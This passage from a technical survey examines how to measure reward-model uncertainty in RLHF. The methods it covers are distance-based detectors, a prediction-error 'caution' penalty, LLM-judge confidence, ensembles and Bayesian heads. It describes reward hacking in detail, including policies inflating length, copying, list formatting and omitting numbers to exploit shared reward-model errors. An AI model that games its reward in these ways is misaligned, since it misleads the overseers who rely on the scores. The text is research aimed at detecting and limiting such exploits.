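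*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used such distances to detect strange or harmful requests. The reference set was helpfulness data, and the detector had to pick out inputs from a separate harmlessness dataset. A relative version of the distance did better than the standard one at every layer and model size tested. The experiment tested only whether the detector could recognise unfamiliar inputs, and the task was fairly easy because harmful requests clearly differ in subject from ordinary ones.

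Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, tested the harder question of whether distance can pick out responses that exploit the reward model. They used four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and fifteen datasets, with each model's responses before reinforcement learning as the reference set. GPT-4 labelled later responses as hacked if they were, for example, overcautious, off-target or repetitive. The hacked responses had much larger Mahalanobis distances than the normal ones, which stayed close to the reference set. In a comparison on one model and dataset, neither Euclidean nor cosine distance separated the two groups clearly.

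However, this worked only in the activations of InfoRM, a reward model that Miao and colleagues designed themselves. Its training maximises

$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y),$$

where $X$ is the input, $S$ the internal representation, $Y$ the human preference and $I$ the mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The second term penalises information about the input that doesn't help to predict the preference. In a standard reward model's activations, the outliers were more scattered and didn't reliably correspond to hacked responses. That is what one would expect if a standard model's activations also record topic, style and vocabulary. An unusual topic then produces a large distance even if it has no effect on the score.

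Miao and colleagues flag a response when its chi-squared probability is below 1%. During reinforcement learning with a standard reward model, the flagged share stayed low at first and then rose sharply, so it could help developers decide when to stop training. But the 1% threshold doesn't give the actual false-alarm rate, because they removed outlying responses from the reference set to make it look Gaussian. This shrinks the covariance and makes ordinary responses more likely to be flagged. The labels also limit the conclusion, because any hack that GPT-4 misclassified as a good answer counted as normal.

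Mahalanobis distance has a further weakness when the reference set contains distinct groups. If half of it is poems and half is computer code, the mean lies somewhere between them, where there may be no examples at all, and a response there gets a distance near zero. Nearest-neighbour distance handles this better but requires keeping every reference vector. It is $\|s - s_{(k)}\|$, where $s_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest vector in the reference set. LeVine and colleagues mention both distances but tested neither, since they wanted a method that works from scores alone. A Bayesian linear head, which the next section covers, uses a formula much like Mahalanobis distance to estimate how uncertain the score is.

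### Caution: the prediction error of a second network

One can also train a network to recognise typical responses, instead of describing them by a mean and covariance. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) adapts a method that encourages reinforcement-learning agents to explore. In that method, a second network learns to predict some features of the states an agent has visited, and the agent earns extra reward where the prediction error is high, because a high error suggests a new state. Yu and colleagues subtract the error from the reward instead of adding it, and call the result caution.

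They freeze the reward model and take the activations at one of its layers, $T(x,y)$, as the target. A smaller network $P_\theta$ receives the same prompt and response and learns to reproduce those activations by minimising the squared error on typical responses. At test time, the error lowers the score:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\|P_\theta(x,y) - T(x,y)\|^2.$$

Caution needs access to the reward model's hidden layers and a supply of prompts, but no human labels. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote up to 512 answers to each problem, and a DeBERTa reward model from OpenAssistant scored them. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on the same Llama model's answers to the training problems in GSM8K, which are school-level maths word problems. They then used it unchanged on harder maths (MATH-500) and a mixed set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). All three test sets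 have known answers, so measuring accuracy did not require a rater or judge.

| Selection by | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, peak | MATH-500, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, peak | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Lowest prediction error | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Score minus error | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

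On GSM8K, accuracy from choosing by reward score alone peaked at a moderate N, then fell by almost 8 points as N grew. With caution, it fell by 1.5 points. The paper's headline improvements of 4.2% and 15.5% are relative, and the larger one compares caution's best result with the plain method's result at N = 512. When both methods used N = 512, caution was 9.6 percentage points more accurate, which is still a large improvement.

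Accuracy depends heavily on which activations the predictor is trained to match. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's activations with those of a randomly initialised network, as in the original exploration method, accuracy at N = 512 never rose above 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution in the same test. A predictor that closely copied the reward model's architecture roughly halved the prediction error but gave slightly lower accuracy than a simpler one. It probably learned to reproduce the activations of unusual responses too, so its prediction error no longer distinguished them from familiar ones.

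Yu and colleagues also prove that caution helps in a simplified setting. Responses are vectors, both the true reward and the learned reward are linear, and the two agree on a subspace $V$ of familiar directions. Let the target be $W^* y$ and the predictor $Wy$, starting from a random matrix $W_0$. Training examples all lie in $V$, so training makes $W$ match $W^*$ there and leaves it equal to $W_0$ in every other direction. The remaining error for a new response is

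$$\|(W_0 - W^*)\,y_\perp\|^2,$$

where $y_\perp$ is the part of $y$ outside $V$. For large random matrices, this is close to a constant times $\|y_\perp\|^2$, so the error measures how far the response departs from the familiar directions. Plain best-of-N, by contrast, spends part of its selection on $y_\perp$. If the learned reward varies as much in the unfamiliar directions as in the familiar ones, the chosen response achieves on average only $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 71\%$ of the true reward that perfect selection would.

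The proof makes the strong assumption that the true reward doesn't depend on $y_\perp$. Under this assumption, nothing unfamiliar can make a response better, so avoiding it sacrifices no true reward. The theory also doesn't reproduce the decline in the experiments, because its formula implies that the true reward of plain best-of-N keeps rising with N, just more slowly than it could. Finally, the predictor in the proof uses only directions in which the reward model is right, while the real one was trained on whatever the policy usually writes.

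### Typical answers and good answers

On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, ignoring the reward model and picking the response with the lowest prediction error beat both other methods. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model is unreliable on these harder problems, so adding its score back makes the selection worse. That fits the results, especially on BigBench-Hard, where selection by score ended at 1.7%. But it doesn't explain why low prediction error should favour correct answers, since the predictor has no information about correctness and was trained only on school maths.

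Choosing by prediction error did favour correct answers. It raised accuracy on BigBench-Hard to 22.9%, while a single random answer was correct at most about 17.3% of the time. That upper limit is the reward score's peak accuracy over all N. The peak can't be lower than the accuracy at N = 1, which is the same for all three methods because there is only one response to choose.

Format probably accounts for part of the gain. The prompts told the model to put its final answer after a fixed marker. In one example, a long, wrong solution without the marker ranked first among 1,000 responses by reward score, and caution moved it down to 996th. In another, caution raised a short, correct solution with the marker from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues say that the penalty alone at least filters out badly formatted answers on easy problems. The 1.7% on BigBench-Hard is lower than guessing would score,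 since many of its questions have only a few possible answers. A result that low suggests that many selected responses contained no answer the grading program could read.

A typicality detector is well suited to finding unreadable answers, which are both atypical and wrong. But a wrong answer is typical when the policy makes the same mistake on most attempts. If Llama misreads a question in 400 of 512 samples, caution doesn't favor the minority that read it correctly. It would also lower the score of an unusual but better method of solving a problem. Among the health summaries from earlier, caution would probably lower the score of the accurate one set out as questions and answers, but not the score of the familiar-looking one that says two drugs work equally well.

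Yu and colleagues use the policy's responses as a substitute for the reward model's training data, and the two may differ. The reward model could be extrapolating on every GSM8K answer, including the typical ones, and the prediction error would still be small. Caution measures how unusual a response is for the policy. To measure how far a response is from the human comparison data, they would have to train the predictor on the responses that people compared.

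### What language-model judges report about their own verdicts

A language-model judge can state its confidence in words. The prompt in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), for example, asks for the better of two outputs and a confidence score from 0 to 100. This requires no access to the model's internals. Nor does agreement across repeated samples, which is the share of $n$ verdicts $v_i$ that match the most common one:

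$$c = \max_v \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[v_i = v].$$

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, found that measuring agreement worked best with ten samples, which takes about ten times as much computation as a single verdict. As an alternative, they trained a linear probe, a small model that predicts from the judge's hidden activations whether its verdict is correct. They trained it to minimise the average of $(\hat y_i - y_i)^2$, where $\hat y_i$ is the predicted probability that the verdict is correct and $y_i$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

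One study tested several signals on JudgeBench, which pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one. Wrong verdicts are the positives, so the AUROC measures how well a signal detects the judge's errors, whereas LeVine and colleagues measured how well unfamiliar text was detected. Energy is computed from the judge's output logits. Semantic entropy measures how much sampled outputs differ in meaning, so it is a measure of agreement.

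| Signal | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest output probability | 46.8% | 51.5% | 51.5% | 43.5% |
| Energy | 48.0% | 50.1% | 67.8% | 71.5% |
| Stated confidence | 46.8% | 58.0% | 69.2% | 64.5% |
| Semantic entropy | 54.7% | 58.1% | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| Probe | 52.4% | 58.1% | 71.2% | 62.0% |

No signal does well on every judge. Energy is the best of the five signals for GPT-OSS but no better than chance for either Llama model, so a developer can't assume that a detector validated on one judge will work on another. Every signal is close to chance for the smallest judge.

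Stated confidence can also seem much better calibrated than it is when the benchmark is easy. For a version of Llama 8B fine-tuned as a judge, the ECE of stated confidence was 0.7% on RewardBench and 26.3% on the harder JudgeBench. Radharapu and colleagues attribute such gaps to overconfidence, which doesn't show on a benchmark where the judge is nearly always right. The probe's ECE was higher on RewardBench (19.0%) than on JudgeBench (13.5%) because it was too cautious on easy pairs.

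Results from ordinary question answering are no more encouraging. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), gpt-4.1-mini answered 50 difficult science questions. Agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence. Stated confidence was better for deciding which answers to withhold, but with so few questions, none of these differences is conclusive. On 50 competition maths problems, the model gave a usable confidence figure only three times.

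Samples can agree on a wrong verdict, and drawing more of them would not fix this. If a judge has learned to prefer crisp claims to careful ones, all ten samples will give the same wrong verdict, and $c$ will equal 1. Repeated sampling measures how much one model's verdicts vary from run to run, not how well its training data support them.

A probe could in principle recognise such consistent mistakes, because it learns from cases where the judge was wrong. But it needs the correct verdict for each training case, and Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't work where none exist. If developers use human preferences as the correct verdicts, the probe learns to predict whether the judge agrees with the raters, even where the raters are wrong.

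## What do ensembles and Bayesian reward models measure?

Reward models that fit the same comparisons equally well can still score a new response differently. Ensembles and Bayesian methods use these differences to estimate epistemic uncertainty. For each response, they give a mean score $\bar r(x,y)$ and an uncertainty $u(x,y)$ in the same units.

### Ensembles and their cheaper versions

The most direct method is to train $K$ reward models separately, score the response with each, and take the mean and standard deviation:

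$$\bar r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x,y), \qquad u(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y) - \bar r(x,y)\big)^2}.$$

If five models score a response 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2 and 1.8, the mean is 2.0 and the uncertainty, measured as the standard deviation, is 0.16. If they score another response 4.0, 0.5, 2.5, −0.5 and 3.5, the mean is still 2.0, but the uncertainty is 1.94. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) made their models differ further by bootstrapping. For each model, they randomly gave every comparison a weight of 2 or 0, so each model trained on a different half of the data.

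Ten separate reward models built on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model need roughly 90 GB of storage, according to *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025). That paper instead trains one model partway and then attaches nine more output heads. *RewardUQ* (Yang, Stante and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, includes three versions of an ensemble that use fewer computing resources than separate models.

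One type of ensemble keeps the base language model frozen and adds 20 small networks, called heads, with different starting weights. The base model turns the prompt and response into an embedding $z$, a vector of activations, and each head turns $z$ into a score. A penalty keeps each head near its own starting weights, because if all the heads converged to the same solution, they would give the same scores.

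Another approach uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a large weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a small correction $BA$, giving $W_0 + BA$. If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the correction has rank 16, $B$ and $A$ together have about 131,000 entries, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$. The experiments used eight such adapters on one base model.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained model. During training, dropout switches off a random selection of activations at each step. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but for this method they leave it on and score the same response 20 times, with a different random selection switched off each time. *RewardUQ* applies dropout just before the output layer of a policy that serves as an implicit reward model.

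These versions differ in what their members can disagree about. Heads on a frozen base model take only $z$ as input, so if the base model maps a strange response to nearly the same embedding as a familiar one, all 20 heads will probably agree about it. LoRA adapters can change the embedding itself. With dropout, the amount of disagreement also depends on how many activations the developer chooses to switch off, which is unrelated to the human data.

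### Why the scores must be centred

The comparisons don't determine the constant $C(x)$, so each member of an ensemble can end up with a different one for the same prompt. Suppose model A scores two answers 3 and 1, and model B scores them −7 and −9. Both models give the first answer an 88% chance of winning. But the first answer's scores, 3 and −7, have a standard deviation of 7.1, which looks like extreme uncertainty even though the models agree exactly on how the answers compare.

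*RewardUQ* deals with this by adding the penalty from Eisenstein and colleagues to each head's loss:

$$\frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_k(x_i,y_{w,i}) + r_k(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)^2.$$

If the penalty brings each pair's sum to zero, both models score the answers 1 and −1, and the standard deviation is 0. The paper calls this step crucial and often overlooked, although its search for the best settings chose $\gamma = 0$ for some base models. The penalty acts only on training pairs, so the members' constants may differ again on an unfamiliar prompt. In that case $u$ would be high even if all the members ranked the answers the same way. A high $u$ could then help detect novelty, but it would be a misleading sign of error.

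Gleave and Irving avoided the problem by measuring the variance of the predicted probability that one summary beats another, since the constants cancel in that probability. But this gives the uncertainty of a comparison, and reinforcement learning usually needs the uncertainty for a single response.

### A Bayesian linear head, by hand

A Bayesian method replaces the $K$ models with a probability distribution over weights. The simplest version keeps the base model frozen and adds one linear output layer, so the score is $r(x,y) = \theta^\top z$. The prior on each weight in $\theta$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is called the prior precision. Training finds the most probable weights $\hat\theta$ by minimising the cross-entropy loss, summed over all comparisons, plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$.

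The exact distribution of the weights given the data has no simple formula. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian centred on $\hat\theta$, whose width depends on how sharply the loss curves there. Where the curve is sharp, even a small change in the weights would fit the comparisons much worse, so the data leave little doubt about them. For one comparison, let $d = z_w - z_l$ be the difference between the embeddings of the preferred and the rejected response. The second derivative of $-\log\sigma(\theta^\top d)$ is $\sigma'(\theta^\top d)\,dd^\top$, where $\sigma' = \sigma(1-\sigma)$. Adding up the comparisons and the prior gives

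$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma'(\hat\theta^\top d_i)\, d_i d_i^\top + \lambda I, \qquad u(x,y) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}.$$

This closely resembles the Mahalanobis distance, with $H^{-1}$ in place of the inverse covariance. A feature adds little to $u$ if the training pairs often differed in it, and a lot if they never did.

The factors $\sigma'(\hat\theta^\top d_i)$ change with $\hat\theta$, so the whole sum has to be recomputed each time new labels update the estimate. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) leaves them out in its practical version, and *RewardUQ* does the same. Without them, $H$ depends only on the feature differences between the compared responses.

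Take the health summaries again and suppose that $z$ has just two features. The first is 1 if the summary makes a crisp claim, and the second is 1 if it contains formulas. In each of 100 training pairs, one summary makes a crisp claim, the other doesn't, and neither contains formulas. Every difference is then $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$. With a prior precision of 1,

$$H = 100\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}101&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

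A summary with features $(1,0)$ has an uncertainty of $\sqrt{1/101} \approx 0.10$, and one with features $(0,1)$ has an uncertainty of 1, about ten times as much. The higher uncertainty is correct in a limited sense, since no rater has compared a summary with formulas to one without.

But this $H$ does not depend on which response the rater chose, because reversing the choice turns $d$ into $-d$, and $(-d)(-d)^\top = dd^\top$. The uncertainty would therefore still be 0.10 if the raters were always wrong to prefer the crisp claim, as they are when a summary turns "no significant difference" into "equally good".

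Putting the factors back changes the numbers but doesn't help with this problem:

| Raters who preferred the crisp claim | Learned weight on it | Uncertainty without factors | Uncertainty with factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 3.36 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| 50 of 100 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0 of 100 | −3.36 | 0.10 | 0.49 |

With the factors, $u$ depends on how one-sided the choices are but not on which side they favour. It is higher when the raters are unanimous, because unanimous choices show that the gap between the scores is wide but not how wide, while a 50-50 split puts the gap close to zero. The table also shows that without the factors, the uncertainty is two to five times too small, so those values are better for ranking responses than as error bars.

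*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) explicitly assumes that some function of uncertainty is an upper bound on the reward's error. It measures uncertainty using both ensemble disagreement and the spread of the raters' labels. The assumption fails in the example, where the learned weight can have the wrong sign even though the raters all agree and the training data are plentiful.

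The problem of the constants also arises with these two features. A summary with features $(1,1)$ has an uncertainty of 1.005, and one with $(0,1)$ has an uncertainty of 1. They differ only in the crisp claim, so the uncertainty of the difference between their scores is $\sqrt{(1,0)\,H^{-1}(1,0)^\top} \approx 0.10$. Anything that both responses share in every comparison cancels, so the data never reduce the uncertainty about it. *RewardUQ* computes $u$ for each response separately, which can make a well-supported comparison look uncertain.

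The exact formula is infeasible for a whole network. For 8 billion parameters, $H$ would have $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, compared with 16.8 million for a linear head with 4,096 features. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) therefore computes $H$ only for a small set of parameters, typically those in the final layer. The paper also notes that the full matrix may not describe a valid Gaussian.

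It is possible to go a little deeper into the network. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied the Laplace approximation to LoRA weights. They treat the score as roughly linear in those weights near $\hat\theta$, which gives

$$u(x,y) = \sqrt{g^\top H^{-1} g},$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the LoRA weights. For a linear head $g$ is simply $z$, so this generalises the formula above. They computed it after ordinary training, which leaves the reward model's scores unchanged. The reward model had only 70 million parameters and learned from the preferences of a 7-billion-parameter reward model instead of human raters. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026), the distribution over weights changes with each new comparison, so there is no need to recompute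 it from all the data. Their method was better calibrated than other Bayesian methods, but on simulated control tasks, and it may behave differently on language.

### Heads that predict a variance

A reward model can also output an uncertainty directly, and this usually measures something else. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, trained on ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and coherence. For each attribute, their model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and training minimises the average of

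$$\log s + \frac{(R-\mu)^2}{2s^2},$$

where $R$ is the rating. The first term discourages a large $s$, and the second discourages a small $s$ when the prediction is far off. For a given $\mu$, the best $s^2$ is the average of $(R-\mu)^2$.

If raters split evenly between 2 and 4 on some kind of response, the best prediction is $\mu = 3$ and $s = 1$, whether there are ten such ratings or ten thousand. With more ratings, the means predicted by an ensemble's members would move closer together, but $s$ would stay at 1. So $s$ mostly measures rater disagreement, which is aleatoric, though the network's errors can also increase it. If the network always predicted a mean of 3.5 for these responses, the best $s^2$ would rise from 1 to 1.25.

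No ratings determine $s$ on an unfamiliar input, so its value there is also an extrapolation. Lou and colleagues tested $s$ on random multiplication problems, such as "233 * 6124 =?" with the response "1426892", and found that it was much larger than on ordinary examples. All three responses they list are correct, so the high $s$ wasn't a sign of a bad response. They took the ordinary examples from the training data and picked ones with consistent scores, which favours a low $s$. The test shows that $s$ separates bare arithmetic from familiar conversation, but a new subject written in ordinary prose would be a harder test.

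To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they trained an ensemble of three such models and took the largest gap between any two scores. This gap was also much larger on the multiplication problems. Discarding the most uncertain cases, as measured by either the gap or the predicted variance, raised accuracy on held-out prompts. For the variance, rater disagreement alone could explain this, because no model can reliably match the labels where raters disagree.

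A small change in training gives $s$ another meaning. In a second version, Lou and colleagues drew a random score from the predicted distribution and minimised its squared distance from the rating. On average that distance is

$$(\mu - R)^2 + s^2,$$

so training pushes $s$ towards zero for every input, however much the raters disagree. Lou and colleagues suggest that what remains of $s$ reflects how familiar the input is. This version did better on RewardBench, with 92.9% against 91.7% for the first version built on the same base model, but they kept the first for their work on uncertainty.

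A variance head is even harder to interpret when the data are comparisons instead of ratings. *RewardUQ* points out that adding Gaussian noise to the scores moves the predicted preference towards 50%. A prediction of 60% could come from a score gap of 0.4 with no noise, or from a gap of 0.8 with noise whose standard deviation is about 2.8. The raters' choices on that pair would look the same in both cases.

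### How well disagreement tracks error

Gleave and Irving tested whether an ensemble's disagreement helps choose which comparisons to label, a method known as active learning. They used human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Each ensemble member started from the same pretrained language model, which had 417 million parameters in the main experiment. They gave each member a new random output layer, then fine-tuned the whole network.

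At each step the program drew 16 unlabelled comparisons and chose one to label, up to a total of 4,096. One strategy chose at random. A second chose the comparison on which the ensemble members disagreed most, and a third chose the one whose predicted probability was closest to 50%. The fourth picked a random member and chose by that member's highest predicted reward. Over five training runs, none of the other three strategies was significantly better than random choice.

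The 50% rule failed because many pairs contain summaries that are about equally good, so raters split on them and one more label adds little. Choosing pairs by disagreement between ensemble members should have avoided this problem. In Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments, a similar method helped on around three quarters of the robot and Atari tasks.

To test whether the disagreement itself was at fault, Gleave and Irving needed the correct probabilities, so they trained an oracle reward model on all the human comparisons. They then trained ensembles on a subset of the comparisons, with labels drawn from the oracle's predictions, and measured the error on each comparison as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's. The rank correlation between this error and the ensemble's disagreement was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42. If error and disagreement were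 jointly Gaussian, a correlation of 0.36 would mean that, of two random comparisons, the one with more disagreement has the larger error about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The same kind of ensemble was well calibrated on the human labels, so good calibration doesn't guarantee that disagreement identifies the errors. Bootstrapping did not significantly change the correlation. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the members share.

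Summarization is a narrow task, and the reward models were weak: the 417-million-parameter model matched only 62% of human choices on test comparisons. The oracle also learned from the raters, so mistakes that the ensemble shares with them don't count as errors. The low correlation therefore means that the ensemble was poor at detecting where it departed from the raters' preferences, which ought to be easier than detecting the mistakes it shares with them.

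*Active Preference Optimization* reports much better results from active learning. Its reward model was more accurate when trained on 5% of the labels, chosen actively, than on 40% chosen at random. It chose labels using the covariance of feature differences instead of disagreement between fine-tuned networks. The two studies also used different data, and Gleave and Irving note that the benefit of active learning depends heavily on the dataset. If a dataset contains many near-duplicates, almost any rule that avoids them will beat random choice, even if its uncertainty estimates are a poor guide to where the model is wrong.

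### Four methods on the same benchmark

*RewardUQ* is the broadest comparison. It tested multiple heads, LoRA adapters, dropout and the Bayesian linear head, each trained on three preference datasets with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. The base models were general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen 3 models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. LoRA adapters and dropout take more compute to run, so *RewardUQ* tested them only on base models with up to 4 billion parameters.

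Each response gets an interval $\bar r \pm \beta u$, with a fixed $\beta$ for each method. A verdict on a pair from RewardBench is confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. For example, scores of $2.0 \pm 0.5$ and $0.5 \pm 0.6$ give a confident verdict, because the first interval starts at 1.5 and the second ends at 1.1. The confident-true rate (CT) is the share of all pairs with a confident, correct verdict, and the confident-false rate (CF) is the share with a confident, wrong one. These rates measure whether confident verdicts are correct, regardless of whether the inputs are unfamiliar.

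A ranking score combines the two rates with the overall accuracy $W$:

$$\text{RS} = \frac{\text{CT}}{W + 0.2(1-W)} - \frac{\text{CF}}{(1-W) + 0.2W}.$$

Suppose two models are both right on 80% of pairs. The first is always confident, so it is confident and right (CT) on 80% of pairs and confident and wrong (CF) on 20%. Its ranking score is 0.40. The second has a CT of 60% and a CF of 5%, and its score is 0.58. The second model scores higher because it is unsure about most of its mistakes, even though it is also unsure about a quarter of its correct verdicts.

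The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but multiple heads did better after training on UltraFeedback, the smallest dataset. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Starting from a Skywork reward model instead of a general Qwen model consistently raised accuracy and the confident-true rate. The improvement was largest for the Bayesian head and multiple heads, which keep the base model frozen and depend entirely on its embeddings. Both did worse than LoRA adapters and dropout when starting from a general model. Most earlier studies started from general models, so *RewardUQ* concludes that they could probably have improved their results without changing their uncertainty method.

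The ranking score improved less and less as models grew. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence, as the confident-false rate fell more slowly than the confident-true rate rose. Calibration error was typically below 0.10 for all four methods. The one clear failure was the multiple-head method on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, where its intervals were much less reliable than on smaller models.

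The extra training that gives the Skywork models their advantage also makes the uncertainty harder to interpret. $H$ includes only the comparisons that trained the linear head, at most 273,000, and none of the 26 million pairs that shaped the embeddings. A response could therefore have high uncertainty even though the base model had learned from many like it. It could also have low uncertainty because the base model had learned to discard whatever made it unusual.

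*RewardUQ* deliberately did not test the methods during policy training, in order to separate the quality of the uncertainty estimates from the effects of reinforcement learning. But the pairs in RewardBench are fixed and were not selected for scoring highly under these reward models. Training moves a policy towards responses that do score highly, so a reward model with a low confident-false rate on the benchmark could still be confidently wrong about many of the responses the policy learns to write.

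## Why do reward models in an ensemble make the same mistakes?

A policy trained on the average score of several reward models can still gain from any mistake they all make. Their agreement also makes the mistaken score look well supported. To test how much protection an ensemble gives, Eisenstein and colleagues controlled what its members had in common.

### Five pretraining runs, each fine-tuned five times

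They pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on the same labelled data, again changing only the seed. They did this at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that stay true to the article.

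The 25 reward models for a task were almost equally accurate on held-out data, but they disagreed much more about responses that one of them had selected. On the Reddit task, an average summary scored 0.67. When one model chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.88 on average. Models from the same pretraining run scored that choice 2.63, and models from other runs scored it 2.35. So about a tenth of the apparent improvement disappears when the scoring model differs only in its fine-tuning seed, and about a quarter when its pretraining seed differs too.

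Eisenstein and colleagues then averaged the scores of five reward models, trained with either different fine-tuning seeds or different pretraining seeds, and evaluated the results with a larger T5 reward model. The first two columns, for the 3-billion-parameter models, give the share of prompts on which the larger model preferred the selected response to one from the starting policy. The last two, for the 220-million-parameter models, give its average score for assistant responses after reinforcement learning at two strengths of the KL penalty.

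| Reward | Reddit, best of 64 | Assistant, best of 32 | After training, β = 0.05 | After training, β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 85.3% | 77.9% | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% | 1.75 | 1.22 |

The gains are a few points in best-of-N and much larger in reinforcement learning, where the policy moves further from its starting point. But halving the penalty made the responses worse in all three rows. With larger reward models, the evaluator's score didn't fall for ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds.

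That evaluator was trained on the same data as the models it was checking, so it probably made some of the same errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead used PaLM 2, a language model that hadn't been trained on those data, they found more cases in which quality fell as the policy moved away.

### The hacks that survived

They also describe five changes in the responses that ensembles did not prevent. On the assistant task, about half of the trained policy's responses were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human data. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and a measure of copying from the post also doubled. News summaries got shorter and left out numbers, presumably because leaving them out avoids getting them wrong.

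The source of the shared mistakes on length and copying is fairly clear. Raters slightly preferred longer summaries with more copied text, so every model could learn this preference from the comparisons, and training then pushed length and copying far beyond anything the raters had seen. The lists are harder to explain, since they were equally common among preferred and rejected responses. Only three of the five members, when used alone, raised the frequency of lists to around 50%, but that was enough for the ensemble average to do the same.

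Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree where the training data don't clearly favor one response, but may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from that data. Suppose five models are trained on summaries that differ in length by a sentence or two, and learn to add 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 or 1.10 points for each extra sentence. For a summary with ten extra sentences, they predict a bonus of 9 to 11 points, with a standard deviation of 0.8. If raters value only the first two extra sentences, the true bonus is 2 and the average prediction is wrong by 8. The standard deviation grows with the number of extra sentences, but here it is only a tenth of the error.

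### Two rooms and a doorway

In a much simpler setting, ensembles removed the problem completely. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze a learned reward and trained a new agent on it from scratch, as Ibarz and colleagues had done with Atari games. Their environment had two rooms joined by a small doorway, and the true reward was for staying in the inner room. The first agent mostly stayed there, so the comparisons used to learn the reward barely covered the outer room.

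With one reward network, some new agents did much better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. The network had given spuriously high rewards to places in the outer room. With the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the first.

Averaging works here because the networks' spurious rewards fall in different places. If a network's errors on 100 unvisited squares are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the largest is about 2.5 on average. Averaging five such networks reduces this to about 1.1, which may well be less than the reward for staying inside.

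This doesn't carry over to language, probably because each network received only the index of the current square, so what it learned about one square had little effect on its estimates for others. The five networks therefore had no common source of error that would make them overrate the same unvisited square. Two responses to a prompt, by contrast, share features such as length and format, and reward models built on the same pretrained model represent those features in the same way. McKinney and colleagues warn that their result may not hold at larger scale, and they also simulated all the preferences from the true reward.

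Their other main experiment used a simulated running robot and varied how long the first agent trained between rounds of comparisons. With more training, that agent performed better but its successors performed worse, even though the number of comparisons stayed the same. The comparisons had become concentrated on good running, so they provided little information about how to get from a bad start to good running.

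### What averaging keeps and what disagreement measures

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a preprint, puts the difference between the two cases into a formula. For one prompt and $J$ reward models, it writes the score that model $j$ gives a response as

$$r_j = q + b_j + e_j.$$

Here $q$ is the response's true quality, $b_j$ is an offset that is the same for every response to the prompt, and $e_j$ is the remaining error, which averages zero over the policy's responses. In the simplest case $e_j = c + u_j$, where all the models share $c$ and the individual errors $u_j$ are independent. If each $e_j$ has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, then $c$ has variance $\rho\sigma^2$ and $u_j$ has variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Averaging divides only the second by $J$:

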